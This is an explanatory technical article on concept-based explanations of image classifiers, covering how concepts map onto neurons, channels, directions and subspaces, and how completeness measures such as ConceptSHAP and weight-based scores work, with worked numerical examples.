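# Completeness of concept-based explanations, and how concepts map onto neurons and channels

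## Neurons, channels, directions and concepts

Concept-based explanations describe a neural network's decisions through properties that people can name, such as textures, shapes and parts of objects, whereas older methods mostly point to pixels or words in the input. For example, the presence of wheels may help explain why a network classifies an image as a vehicle (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*). Most concept-based methods were developed for image classifiers, though researchers have since applied some of them to language models.

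An explanation of this kind makes a claim about the inside of the network. To check it, we need to know which parts of the network represent the concept "wheels", and whether the listed concepts account for the decision or the network also used something unlisted.

### What a layer computes

A small classifier might take a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and return three scores, for "vehicle", "bird" and "fish". Its input is a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The smallest unit of a layer is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in many networks replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that photograph. Training sets the weights without anyone assigning a meaning to any neuron.

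Many image networks use convolutional layers, which apply small sets of weights, called filters, at every position of the image. Suppose the first layer has eight filters, each covering a patch of three by three pixels. Each filter then has 27 weights (nine pixels times three colours) and one constant. Applying a filter across the whole photograph gives a channel, which is a map of 32 by 32 activations that are high where the patch fits the filter's pattern. The eight filters give eight channels, or 8,192 neurons.

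*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes such a layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. In the notation of *Feature Visualization* (2017), a neuron is a single cell of the cube, [x, y, z], and a channel is the whole slice [:, :, z]. Usage in the field is looser, and even *Feature Visualization* often calls a channel a "neuron".

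### Splitting the network in two

Finding concepts inside a network requires choosing a layer to examine. This choice splits the classifier f into two parts. The early part, h, turns a photograph x into activations z = h(x) at that layer. The later part, g, turns those activations into the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)). The split doesn't change the network.

Where the network is split matters, though. If the split comes just before the last layer, g is often just a weighted sum for each class, so one can read off what each activation adds to a score. With an earlier split, g contains several layers, and the effect of changing one activation may depend on all the others. Layers also differ in which concepts one can read from them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from each layer's activations.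 Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as people and objects, rose in the later layers.

Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function on inputs. For the concept "wheels", it gives each photograph a number between 0 (no wheels) and 1 (wheels). The network does not contain this function explicitly, so a method needs a second function, an extractor, to estimate the same number from the activations z. Methods differ largely in what the extractor reads. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a survey by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), describes the simplest case, in which the extractor reads a single neuron or channel. In the more general case, now standard, it reads many neurons or channels and gives each a weight.

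### Directions, bases and subspaces

Two neurons are enough to draw what such a list of weights means. Put the activation of neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and that of neuron 2 on the vertical axis. Every photograph is now a point, and one with activations 3 and 1 lies at (3, 1). A direction is an arrow from the origin, written as a pair of weights, for instance v = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. The dot product of the point and the arrow multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

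3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

The value 2.6 is how far the point lies along the arrow. If photographs with wheels have high dot products with v and other photographs have low ones, v can serve as a concept vector for wheels, even when neither neuron detects wheels by itself. A neuron is also a direction. Neuron 1, for example, is the arrow (1, 0). Saying that one neuron carries a concept is therefore a special case of saying that some direction carries it.

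A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to build every point in exactly one way. The two neuron axes form a basis, and so do v and a perpendicular arrow, u = (0.8, −0.6). In this new basis, the same photograph has the coordinates 2.6 and 1.8. No information is lost, since 2.6v + 1.8u = (3, 1). Real layers commonly have thousands of dimensions. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) presents choosing a basis as the practical way to explain such a layer, because a person can then examine one direction at a time.

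Which basis people can interpret is an empirical question. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than the neuron axes, which is evidence in favor of the neuron basis. But one unit in the same network responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. According to *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), such mixtures may arise because a network can represent more features than it has neurons.

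A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two directions that are not parallel give a plane. Some methods use a subspace for a single concept because the concept may vary in more than one way. Wheels, for example, may vary in size and viewing angle, and a single number would not distinguish the two.

In a convolutional layer, a direction can have one weight per channel, applied at every position, or one weight per neuron. Kim and colleagues use one weight per neuron, unrolling a layer of width w, height h and c channels into a single list of w × h × c activations. The activation along such a direction can depend on where in the picture a concept, such as wheels, appears.

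### Heatmaps and concept explanations

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel of an input image by its importance for a class score. Many methods calculate this importance from how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. The heatmap shows where in the image the evidence was, but not what the network recognised there.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate what heatmaps leave out with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. A reader cannot tell from it whether colour or shape was decisive, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. When they divided the same prediction among the channels of one layer, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture,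 and channels for "red spot" and "black eyes" contributed at the head. In their second example, a network estimates age from faces. Its heatmaps mark the eye region for a small child, a young adult and a person over sixty, but the features behind the three predictions range from large irises to heavy wrinkles.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute".

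Suppose that each cell in the cube of activations contributes some amount to the class score. Adding up these contributions over all channels gives a heatmap with one number per position, while adding them up over all positions gives one number per channel. If a "round shape" channel contributes 2 at the position of a wheel and a "dark rubber" channel contributes 1, the heatmap has a 3 there, and it would have the same 3 if the two amounts were swapped. The sum over positions keeps the channels separate but loses where the evidence was. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both ways of adding up extremely lossy.

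Heatmaps can also fail to show people which part of an image a network relied on. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with a caption written at the bottom, so that a network could use either the object or the caption, and determined separately which one it used. Fifty people then judged from heatmaps which mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The object and caption were in different parts of the picture, so knowing where the network found its evidence should have been enough to answer correctly. The experiment shows that people can misread heatmaps even in a simple case, though it tested only two heatmap methods and the result may not apply to others.

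A difficulty specific to concept explanations is that people choose the words. Achtibat and colleagues named their channels by looking at example images, and call the names subjective. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. Giving all these channels the same label would hide those differences.

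### Concepts named in advance and concepts discovered

Users can choose concepts before examining the network. In the method of Kim and colleagues, a user studying the concept of stripes collects photographs of striped things, sometimes no more than 30, and a set of random photographs for contrast. A linear classifier is trained to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. The user can study any concept for which examples exist, even if it was not among the network's training labels.

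But the method can only test concepts that someone has thought to propose. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* and propose an algorithm that discovers the concepts instead. It cuts the images of one class into segments at three levels of detail, runs every segment through the network, and groups the segments whose activations lie close together. Each group is a candidate concept, which a person can then inspect and name, for example "tyre" or "police logo". For the class "basketball", the most important group on their measure was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, a ranking few people would have predicted. When they inspected 50 of the training images, 48 contained a jersey.

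Discovering concepts also has drawbacks. The groups may not match anything people have a word for, and someone still has to label them. Lee and colleagues credit discovery methods with completeness "by design", which seems too generous because what discovered concepts retain depends on how well the activations can be rebuilt from them. Kůr and colleagues can guarantee a complete set without further assumptions only when the rebuilding is exact. A method that keeps only the ten largest groups of segments discards information that g may have used.

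### Wheels without the road

Suppose that in the two-neuron example, v stands for wheels, u stands for road, and g computes the "vehicle" score by adding the two coordinates. The photograph at (3, 1) then scores 2.6 + 1.8 = 4.4, and an explanation that names only wheels accounts for 2.6 of it. A second photograph shows the same wheels on a bare studio floor. Its wheels coordinate is also 2.6, but its road coordinate is 0, so its "vehicle" score is 2.6. No formula that takes only the wheels coordinate can return both scores, because that coordinate is the same for both photographs. The wheels-only explanation of the first photograph is therefore true but incomplete, and formal completeness scores measure this kind of shortfall.

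Real classifiers do use backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of the ImageNet photograph collection into nine broad classes, including "vehicle", and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on ordinary photographs labelled about 35% of the images correctly in full but incorrectly when the object was pasted onto a random background. The cutting and pasting may have caused some of those errors. A fairer comparison pastes objects onto both random backgrounds and backgrounds from other images of the same class. Accuracy was lower on the random backgrounds, by 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes and by 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

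Newer networks still use an object's surroundings to classify it. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 vision models and found that taking an object out of its natural surroundings lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When the object was painted out, six representative models still identified its exact class from the background 13.3% of the time on average, although ImageNet has a thousand classes. The object therefore provides most of the evidence, but the surroundings also contribute. *TExplain* (2023), which uses a language model to describe a classifier's internal features in words, found "street" among the dominant features for wheeled vehicles, along with "truck" and "car".

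The presence of a concept in an image does not prove that the network used it. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van that Ghorbani and colleagues examined, and their algorithm found it as a concept, but its measured importance for the class was low, while the tyres and the police logo mattered. Each concept therefore has to be tested. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that showing a named concept has some influence is not a sufficient test, because several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the main one is missing from the list.

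Several kinds of evidence bear on both questions. A mathematical proof can establish what must hold for any network that meets its assumptions, such as how far the output can drift when the concepts rebuild the activations imperfectly, but not whether anyone would recognise the concepts. Comparing activations with labelled images can show that a channel is active where the wheels are, but not whether g uses that channel. Attribution methods divide an output score among neurons, channels or concepts, and the shares depend on the rule used to divide it. Reconstruction tests measure how much of the activations or the output one can recover from the concepts alone, though a set of concepts can do well on these tests and mean nothing to a reader. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a cue in the training data or remove a concept from the network so that they know what a correct explanation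 should contain, but the setting is simpler than ordinary use. Studies with people can show whether an explanation helps someone understand or predict the network, though people may also find a false explanation convincing.

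## What completeness means and what can be proved

In the example of the wheels and the road, an explanation that named only the wheels accounted for 2.6 of a "vehicle" score of 4.4. Researchers use "completeness" for two ways of measuring such a shortfall. Model completeness measures how well one can recover the network's outputs from the concept scores alone. Attribution completeness concerns whether the concepts' shares of an output score, plus a fixed baseline, add up to that score.

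An explanation can have either property without the other. Concept scores may contain everything needed to recover the output without dividing it among the concepts. An explanation may also divide the output into shares that add up exactly, but only because one share belongs to a leftover term that nobody can interpret.

### Recovering predictions from concept scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for model completeness. They take the dot product of each concept vector, which has length 1, with the activations at every position of the image. They set products below a threshold to zero, because a low product only means that this part of the image is not close to the concept. They then rescale the vector of products at each position to a common length. The resulting list of numbers, v(x), is the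 only information about image x that the test uses.

The prediction now has to come from v(x). The later part of the network, g, takes activations as its input, so Yeh and colleagues train a small network, ψ, to turn v(x) back into activations. They leave g unchanged. The score is

completeness = (accuracy of g(ψ(v(x))) − chance) / (accuracy of f(x) − chance)

where the first accuracy is the best that any ψ can reach. With ten equally common classes, chance is 10%. If the network labels 90% of photographs correctly and the concept scores allow 70%, completeness is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the concepts allow nothing better than guessing, and a score of 1 that they allow the network's full accuracy.

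Keeping g ties the score to the network under study, and training ψ alone takes less compute. Training a new classifier on v(x) would be simpler, but its accuracy would measure how well the concepts predict the labels, regardless of what the network does. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh and colleagues later defined the concept scores without the threshold and noted that the measure works for concepts users label by hand as well as for discovered ones.

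Completeness measures accuracy against the true labels, so a high score does not require agreement with the network. If f(x) and g(ψ(v(x))) are each right on 90% of photographs but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20% of the photographs and completeness is still 1. Accuracy also depends only on the top class, so the other class scores may be badly wrong. The definition uses the best possible ψ, but in practice we have only the ψ that training found. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that with a learned map of this kind, random concept vectors can score higher than the weights of the network's own last layer.

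In one special case no ψ is needed. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, consider a single concept that is either present (c = 1) or absent (c = −1) and a network with two possible outputs, 1 and −1. They replace the true labels with the network's own predictions. The best one can then do is to guess the more common prediction for photographs with the concept, and likewise for photographs without it. The accuracy of this guess is

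1/2 + 1/2 × ( |E[f(x) | c = 1]| × P(c = 1) + |E[f(x) | c = −1]| × P(c = −1) )

where E is the average prediction and P the proportion of photographs. Suppose half of the photographs contain wheels, and the network predicts "vehicle" for 90% of those and for 20% of the rest. The two averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.85. Subtracting chance as before gives a completeness of (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

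This formula depends only on how often the concept and the prediction occur together. The result would be the same if the network responded only to the road and wheels were just a good predictor of a road. High completeness is therefore evidence that the concepts are enough to predict the output, but not that the network uses them.

Feng and colleagues read completeness as a measure of whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction. They argue that the test of Kim and colleagues, which uses the output's sensitivity to a concept vector, instead measures whether the concept is necessary. Their proof of the claim about necessity holds only for the last layer, with activations of length 1 and a threshold for positive predictions so high that the activations of every positive example must point almost exactly along the class's weight vector.

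### Why all but one of the needed concepts can score zero

Yeh and colleagues illustrate their score with a network that computes an "exclusive or" (XOR). With three concepts, the network outputs 1 when an odd number of them is present and 0 otherwise. Each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the others. Knowing which of the first two concepts are present therefore doesn't help predict the output. For example, if exactly one of them is present, the output is 1 without the third concept and 0 with it, and both cases are equally likely. The best possible accuracy with two concepts is 50%, the same as chance, so their completeness is 0. All three together have a completeness of 1. However many concepts the network uses, leaving out one reduces the score to 0.

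A low score therefore does not show that the listed concepts are irrelevant, because they may all be needed along with one that is missing. In the XOR example, a researcher who adds concepts one at a time and keeps only those that raise the score would also stop before finding the full set. Few real classifiers are likely to compute anything as extreme as XOR over all of their concepts, but milder versions are easy to imagine. For example, a texture might count towards one animal when the head is round and towards another when it is long.

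Yeh and colleagues also use the XOR example to criticize methods that rank concepts by sensitivity. Sensitivity is a linear approximation of how the output changes as a concept grows stronger. In an XOR network, the same concept raises the output in some images and lowers it in others, so its average sensitivity may be close to zero even though every prediction depends on it.

### Dividing the score among the concepts

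Once a set of concepts has a high completeness score, one may want to know how much each concept contributes to it. The XOR example rules out the obvious approach, which is to score each concept alone, because every concept would get zero. Yeh and colleagues turn to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the earnings of a team among its members, and call the result ConceptSHAP. Write K(S) for the completeness of a set S and m for the number of concepts. The share of concept i is

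share(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ K(S with i) − K(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the size of the set. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. Put the concepts in a random order, add them one by one, and note how much completeness rises when concept i joins. Its share is the average rise over all orders. The fraction in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the concepts in S come before i.

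With three XOR concepts, completeness stays at 0 until the third concept is added, then rises to 1. Each concept comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit.

Shapley values are the only shares that meet four requirements, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that raise the score of every other set by the same amount get equal shares.
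- Dummy: a concept that never changes the score of any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if the completeness measure is a weighted sum of two other measures, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares under those two.

Additivity is useful when a network has many classes. Yeh and colleagues calculate completeness separately on the photographs of each class, and the overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by class size. Because of additivity, a concept's overall share is the same weighted average of its shares for the individual classes. A grass texture, for example, can matter for rabbits and squirrels but not for whales.

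The axioms make the division fair, but any flaw in the completeness score carries over to the shares. The symmetry axiom also makes a concept look half as important if the list contains it twice. Two nearly identical concept vectors that together score 0.8 get 0.4 each. Calculating the shares exactly would require a score for every subset of the concepts, and twenty concepts have over a million subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression. For a classifier of film reviews, they report shares of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141 for four concepts. These add up to 0.90, but the completeness of the set is 0.97, so the published numbers satisfy the efficiency axiom only roughly.

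ConceptSHAP gives each concept a share of an accuracy measured over a whole collection of photographs, so it does not measure how much wheels contributed to the "vehicle" score of one photograph.

### Splitting one class score at the last layer

For a single photograph, the simplest case is a layer followed only by a weighted sum. The score of a class is then w · z + b, where z is the list of activations, w the list of weights for that class and b a constant. Suppose we can write the activations as a sum of parts, one for each concept and one for whatever lies perpendicular to all of them:

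z = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ + z⊥

The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

score = b + w · z₁ + w · z₂ + … + w · zₘ + w · z⊥

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines the relevance of concept i as w · zᵢ. Each part zᵢ may lie along a single direction or in a subspace of several dimensions, since the derivation is the same for both. Attribution completeness holds by construction, with b as the baseline.

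Many image networks average each channel over all positions just before the last layer. An average is a scaled sum, so the relevance of a concept is the average of its relevances at each position. This gives one heatmap per concept, which shows where in the image the concept contributed to the class. The heatmaps of all the parts add up to the ordinary heatmap.

A layer with two channels shows what we can and cannot conclude from such a split. Suppose the activations for a photograph are (2, 1), the "vehicle" weights are (3, 4), and the constant is zero. The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, with 6 from channel 1 and 4 from channel 2.

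The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) could also serve as the concept vectors. The activations (2, 1) are their sum, (1, 0) + (1, 1). The first vector contributes 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3 and the second contributes 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. These contributions also add up to 10, so both splits are complete.

The direction (1, 0) is channel 1, and it appears in both lists. Its relevance is 6 in the first list and 3 in the second, because in the second list the direction (1, 1) accounts for one of the two units of activation in channel 1. A concept's relevance therefore depends on which other concepts are on the list, even when the network, the photograph and the concept vector stay the same.

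For a fixed list of directions, the split is unique only if no direction is a combination of the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concept subspaces overlap, which is not quite enough. The lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet only at the origin, but with all three directions listed, one could report a split of 6 and 4, or 3 and 7, or many mixtures of the two.

The derivation applies to raw class scores, or logits. Most classifiers convert these into probabilities with the softmax function, and the probabilities do not split in this way. The perpendicular part z⊥ contains everything the concepts miss, so the sum is correct however poor the concepts are. Kumar and Ahuja object that z⊥ is uninterpretable and cannot be part of the explanation that a user sees.

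### A completeness score from the weights alone

To measure how much the leftover matters, Vielhaben and colleagues divide the weights in the same way as the activations. Let w⊥ be the part of the weight vector perpendicular to all the concepts. Their completeness score for a class is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. If η is 1, the class weights have no part outside the concepts, and the leftover contributes nothing to the score of any photograph at all. This is a strong guarantee, and it requires no data and no learned map.

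Values of η below 1 are harder to interpret. If we keep only channel 2 in the example, the missing part of the weights is (3, 0), so η = 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. But channel 2 contributes only 4 of the 10 points in our photograph, or 40%. It contributes the whole score for a photograph with activations (0, 1) and nothing for one with activations (2, 0). η is 0.64 in each case because the formula doesn't take into account how often or how strongly each direction is active in the data. If channel 1 were zero in every photograph the network received, channel 2 alone would recover every score exactly, but η would still be 0.64.

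The value of η also depends on the units in which a channel is measured. Suppose we double the activations of channel 1 and halve its weight. The activations are now (4, 1), the weights are (1.5, 4), and the contributions are still 6 and 4. The network's outputs are unchanged, but η for channel 2 rises from 0.64 to 0.88. A fixed target for η, such as the 0.5 at which Vielhaben and colleagues stop adding concepts in their experiments, may therefore be a different standard for different networks.

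### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Discovery methods often look for concepts from which they can rebuild the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the perpendicular directions that rebuild a set of activations with the smallest squared error. Yeh and colleagues proved that these directions also maximise a squared-error version of completeness if the rest of the network preserves all distances and the network predicts every label with certainty. They call these conditions extremely stringent, since later layers can turn a tiny difference in the activations into a large difference in the output.

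The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 replaces the preservation of distances with a much weaker condition. Its basic object is a concept autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that turns activations into concept scores and a decoder D that turns the scores back into activations. Most discovery methods fit this description. The framework defines three errors, each of them a root mean square over the same collection or distribution of inputs:

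- Reconstruction error is the distance between the activations z and the rebuilt activations D(E(z)).
- Fidelity error is the difference between the network's output g(z) and the output from the rebuilt activations, g(D(E(z))).
- Completeness error is the difference between g(z) and the best prediction of it that any function could make from the concept scores E(z).

Kůr and colleagues prove that

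completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The main assumption is that the later part of the network, g, is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor L: |g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ L × |z − z′| for any two lists of activations z and z′. Many networks satisfy this condition, including those built from weighted sums and the usual replacement of negative values with zero. The only other assumption is that the errors are finite.

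The right-hand inequality holds because, for every photograph, the two outputs in the fidelity error differ by at most L times the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations, and squaring, averaging and taking the root preserves this bound. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the concept scores and then applying g is one of the functions that the definition of completeness error allows. The best allowed function is therefore at least as good, so its error is at least as low.

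The two-channel example shows how much the three quantities can differ. Suppose the data are two photographs, with activations (2, 1) and (0, 1) and scores 10 and 4. If we keep only channel 2 and the decoder sets channel 1 to zero, both photographs have activations (0, 1).

The distances between original and rebuilt activations are 2 and 0, which gives a reconstruction error of √2, or about 1.4. For a single class, L is the length of the weight vector, here 5, so the limit on the right is about 7.1. The rebuilt score is 4 for both photographs, which is wrong by 6 and by 0, so the fidelity error is about 4.2. Channel 2 has the same value in both photographs, so the best possible prediction is 7 for each, and the completeness error is 3.

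A small reconstruction error guarantees completeness, but a large one does not show that anything important is missing. If we keep only the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is parallel to the weights, the photograph at (2, 1) becomes (1.2, 1.6). The rebuilt activations are a distance of 1 from the original, but the score is still 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, because the lost part contributes nothing to the score for this class.

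Kůr and colleagues also measured how loose the limits are in practice, on a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods, fitting them on half of a sample of 25,000 photographs and measuring the errors on the other half. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the theoretical limit just before the last layer, and about a tenth at an earlier split, after the last convolutional block. L is determined by the direction that the last layer stretches most, while the actual errors lay mostly in directions to which the layer responds weakly. At the earlier split, errors at different positions in the image also partly cancel when the network averages over them.

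They then searched for functions that recover the outputs from the concept scores better than the decoder does. The best ones reduced the error by at most about 9%. Better functions may exist, so the true completeness error remains unknown, but the decoder seems to be a reasonable stand-in.

Because the definition of completeness error allows any function, a lookup table can return every output exactly if a concept score takes a different value for each photograph in a finite collection. The completeness error is then zero. Nearly any score with enough decimal places meets this condition, including a random one. The measured value is therefore meaningful only when the function is fitted on some photographs and tested on others, as Kůr and colleagues did. Even then, it counts any information the scores carry, whether or not that information belongs to the concept they are named after (a problem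 known as leakage). The definition of Yeh and colleagues is stricter in one respect, because every prediction has to pass through the original g.

### When different ways of assigning shares agree

The same framework covers attribution completeness. Write γ for the decoder followed by the later part of the network, so that γ turns concept scores v into a class score. The baseline is γ(0), the class score when all concept scores are zero. Kůr and colleagues compare three common rules for the share of a concept:

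- Insertion: set all other concepts to zero and subtract the baseline from the resulting score.
- Occlusion: set this concept to zero and record how much the score falls.
- Gradient-times-input: multiply the concept's score by the sensitivity of the class score to it.

If γ is a weighted sum plus a constant, all three rules give each concept a share equal to its score times its weight, because adding the concept, removing it and following the slope all change the total by that amount. The shares then add up exactly. This case covers a large part of the field, because most discovery methods have a decoder of this form and many researchers work just before the last layer.

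*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) proves that, at that layer, several rules for ranking concepts, including occlusion and gradient-times-input, are optimal on common tests that delete or insert concepts in order of importance. This is because the score is a plain sum of the concepts' contributions, so removing the largest contributions first lowers it fastest.

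The shares add up to the score from the rebuilt activations, which may differ from the network's own score. In the ResNet-50 test, the shares summed to the rebuilt score, up to rounding, for all four methods whose decoders had this form. The rebuilt score differed from the network's own score by about 6 points, so the sum of the shares did too.

With an earlier layer or a more complicated decoder, γ is no longer a weighted sum and the rules may disagree. Suppose the class score is the product of a wheels score and a road score, and both are 1, so the class score is also 1. Insertion gives each concept 0, because either one alone produces a score of 0. Occlusion gives each concept 1, because removing either one reduces the score to 0, and gradient-times-input also gives each 1. The shares add up to 0 under insertion and 2 under the other two rules, but they should add up to the class score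 of 1.

Kůr and colleagues limit this gap by the curvature of γ. If the slope of γ changes by at most M times the distance moved, then for each of the three rules

gap ≤ M × √E[|v|⁴]

where the gap is the root mean square difference between the rebuilt score and the baseline plus the shares, and |v| is the length of the list of concept scores. The proof replaces γ with a flat approximation, for which the shares do add up, and bounds the error of that replacement. In the product example M is 1 and |v|² is 2, so the limit is 2 and the actual gap is 1.

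In practice this guarantee is very weak. The ResNet-50 test included one decoder that was not a weighted sum. With 50 concepts, the gap reached 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion, while gradient-times-input stayed within 0.25 throughout. The theoretical limit on the total error of the shares was between about 1,700 and 2,700, hundreds of times the actual error. This limit was also an estimate, because Kůr and colleagues had to find M by sampling. Strictly speaking, no finite M exists for that decoder, because it replaces negative values with zero, which makes its slope jump at certain points.

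### Many complete explanations of one score

The agreement between the three rules holds for a given list of concept vectors. It does not help to choose the list. In the two-channel example, keep (1, 0) as the first direction and vary the second:

| Second direction | Coordinates of (2, 1) | Contributions to the score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 6 + 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 3 + 7 |
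| (2, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0 + 10 |
| (5, 1) | −3 and 1 | −9 + 19 |

Channel 1 contributes more than half of the score, or nothing, or counts against the class, and every row is complete.

The same is true of layers of any size. Suppose the concept vectors b₁, b₂ and so on are the columns of an invertible matrix B. The concept scores are then v = B⁻¹z, and Bv returns the activations exactly. Reconstruction error is zero, so fidelity error and completeness error are also zero, whatever the later layers compute. At a linear last layer, the score equals b plus the sum of the terms vᵢ × (w · bᵢ), so the shares add up, and η is 1 because the concept vectors span the whole activation space. Only the score of Yeh and colleagues can fall short of full completeness, because its threshold and rescaling discard some information.

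This argument holds even if the directions are meaningless. A square matrix of random numbers almost always has an inverse. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so 2,048 random directions explain it completely.

Preferring short lists would exclude the random directions but favour an explanation that is no more informative. For a single class at the last layer, the class's own weight vector is always enough as the only concept vector. In the example, this is the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has an η of 1, a completeness error of zero, and a concept score equal to the class score divided by 5. The explanation amounts to saying that the photograph is a vehicle because its "vehicle" score is high. Kumar and Ahuja use the last layer's weights as their example of a perfectly faithful explanation, arguing that no explanation can be more faithful to a model than the model itself.

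Testing for completeness can therefore rule out a set of concepts, but it doesn't show which of several complete sets is better. Channel 2 alone is incomplete because two photographs with the same value in that channel have scores of 10 and 4. The channels and the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are both complete sets, so choosing between them requires another criterion, such as whether people recognise the concepts or whether changing one concept in the image changes only that concept's score.

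In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) look for mathematical grounds for choosing between sets of concepts. They study when a discovery method provably recovers a set of known concepts rather than a different set. PCA and a related method, independent component analysis, can do so if the concepts vary independently and do not follow a normal distribution. Independence is a strong assumption for concepts such as wheels and roads, which tend to appear together. Leemann and colleagues also propose methods for dependent concepts, but stress that the conditions for a guarantee remain strict.

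## Which concepts each definition can express

A list of concepts can only contain what the definition of "concept" allows. If only single channels count, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) cannot be on the list, however well it matches wheels. Vielhaben and colleagues order the common definitions from narrow to wide: single neurons or channels, perpendicular directions, arbitrary directions, and subspaces. Each includes the previous ones as special cases. Defining concepts as regions with curved boundaries allows still more concepts.

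### From channels to subspaces

The narrowest definition, which equates a concept with a single channel, works when one channel is active for wheels and for little else. Achtibat and colleagues use this definition, as does Network Dissection, a method that compares channels with labelled regions of images. Under this definition, the extractor in the framework of Kůr and colleagues needs no training because it only selects part of the layer. The definition fails when a concept is spread over several channels, for example when wheels are represented by the direction (0.6, 0.8) across two channels.

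Perpendicular directions, such as those PCA finds, can express this concept, but they cannot express two concepts whose directions are less than 90° apart. Suppose that a dog's snout lies along (1, 0) and its ears along (0.6, 0.8). A perpendicular set can contain only one of these vectors. A set that need not be perpendicular can contain both, and a photograph at (0.6, 0.8) then has the coordinates 0 for the snout and 1 for the ears. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that nothing in a network generally forces related concepts, such as the parts of an animal, to be perpendicular.

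Most methods therefore allow arbitrary directions. For example, Kim and colleagues use linear classifiers, while non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) reconstructs activations as sums of non-negative vectors with non-negative weights.

A single direction can fail to capture a concept that varies with viewing angle. Suppose a layer places a photograph of a wheel seen at angle θ at the point (cos θ, sin θ), so that all wheels lie on a circle of radius 1, and places photographs without wheels at the origin. Along any unit direction in the plane of the circle, the dot products for wheels range from −1 to 1, so some wheels score 0, just like photographs without wheels. The whole plane works better because the projection onto it has length 1 for every wheel and 0 for everything else, and its two coordinates give the angle. A method that offers only single directions might spread such a curved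 concept over many of them.

Vielhaben and colleagues report that they need fewer concepts to reach a given completeness when concepts can be subspaces. But this comparison favours subspaces, because a ten-dimensional concept counts as one concept even though it gives the reader ten numbers to interpret.

### Regions with curved boundaries

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses a network that classifies tigers, lions, zebras and cows to show how a single direction can fail to express a concept such as stripes. If the last layer computes a weighted sum for each class, the layer before it has to separate the four species. But the network doesn't have to group tigers and zebras together, so there may be no single direction that separates striped animals from the others.

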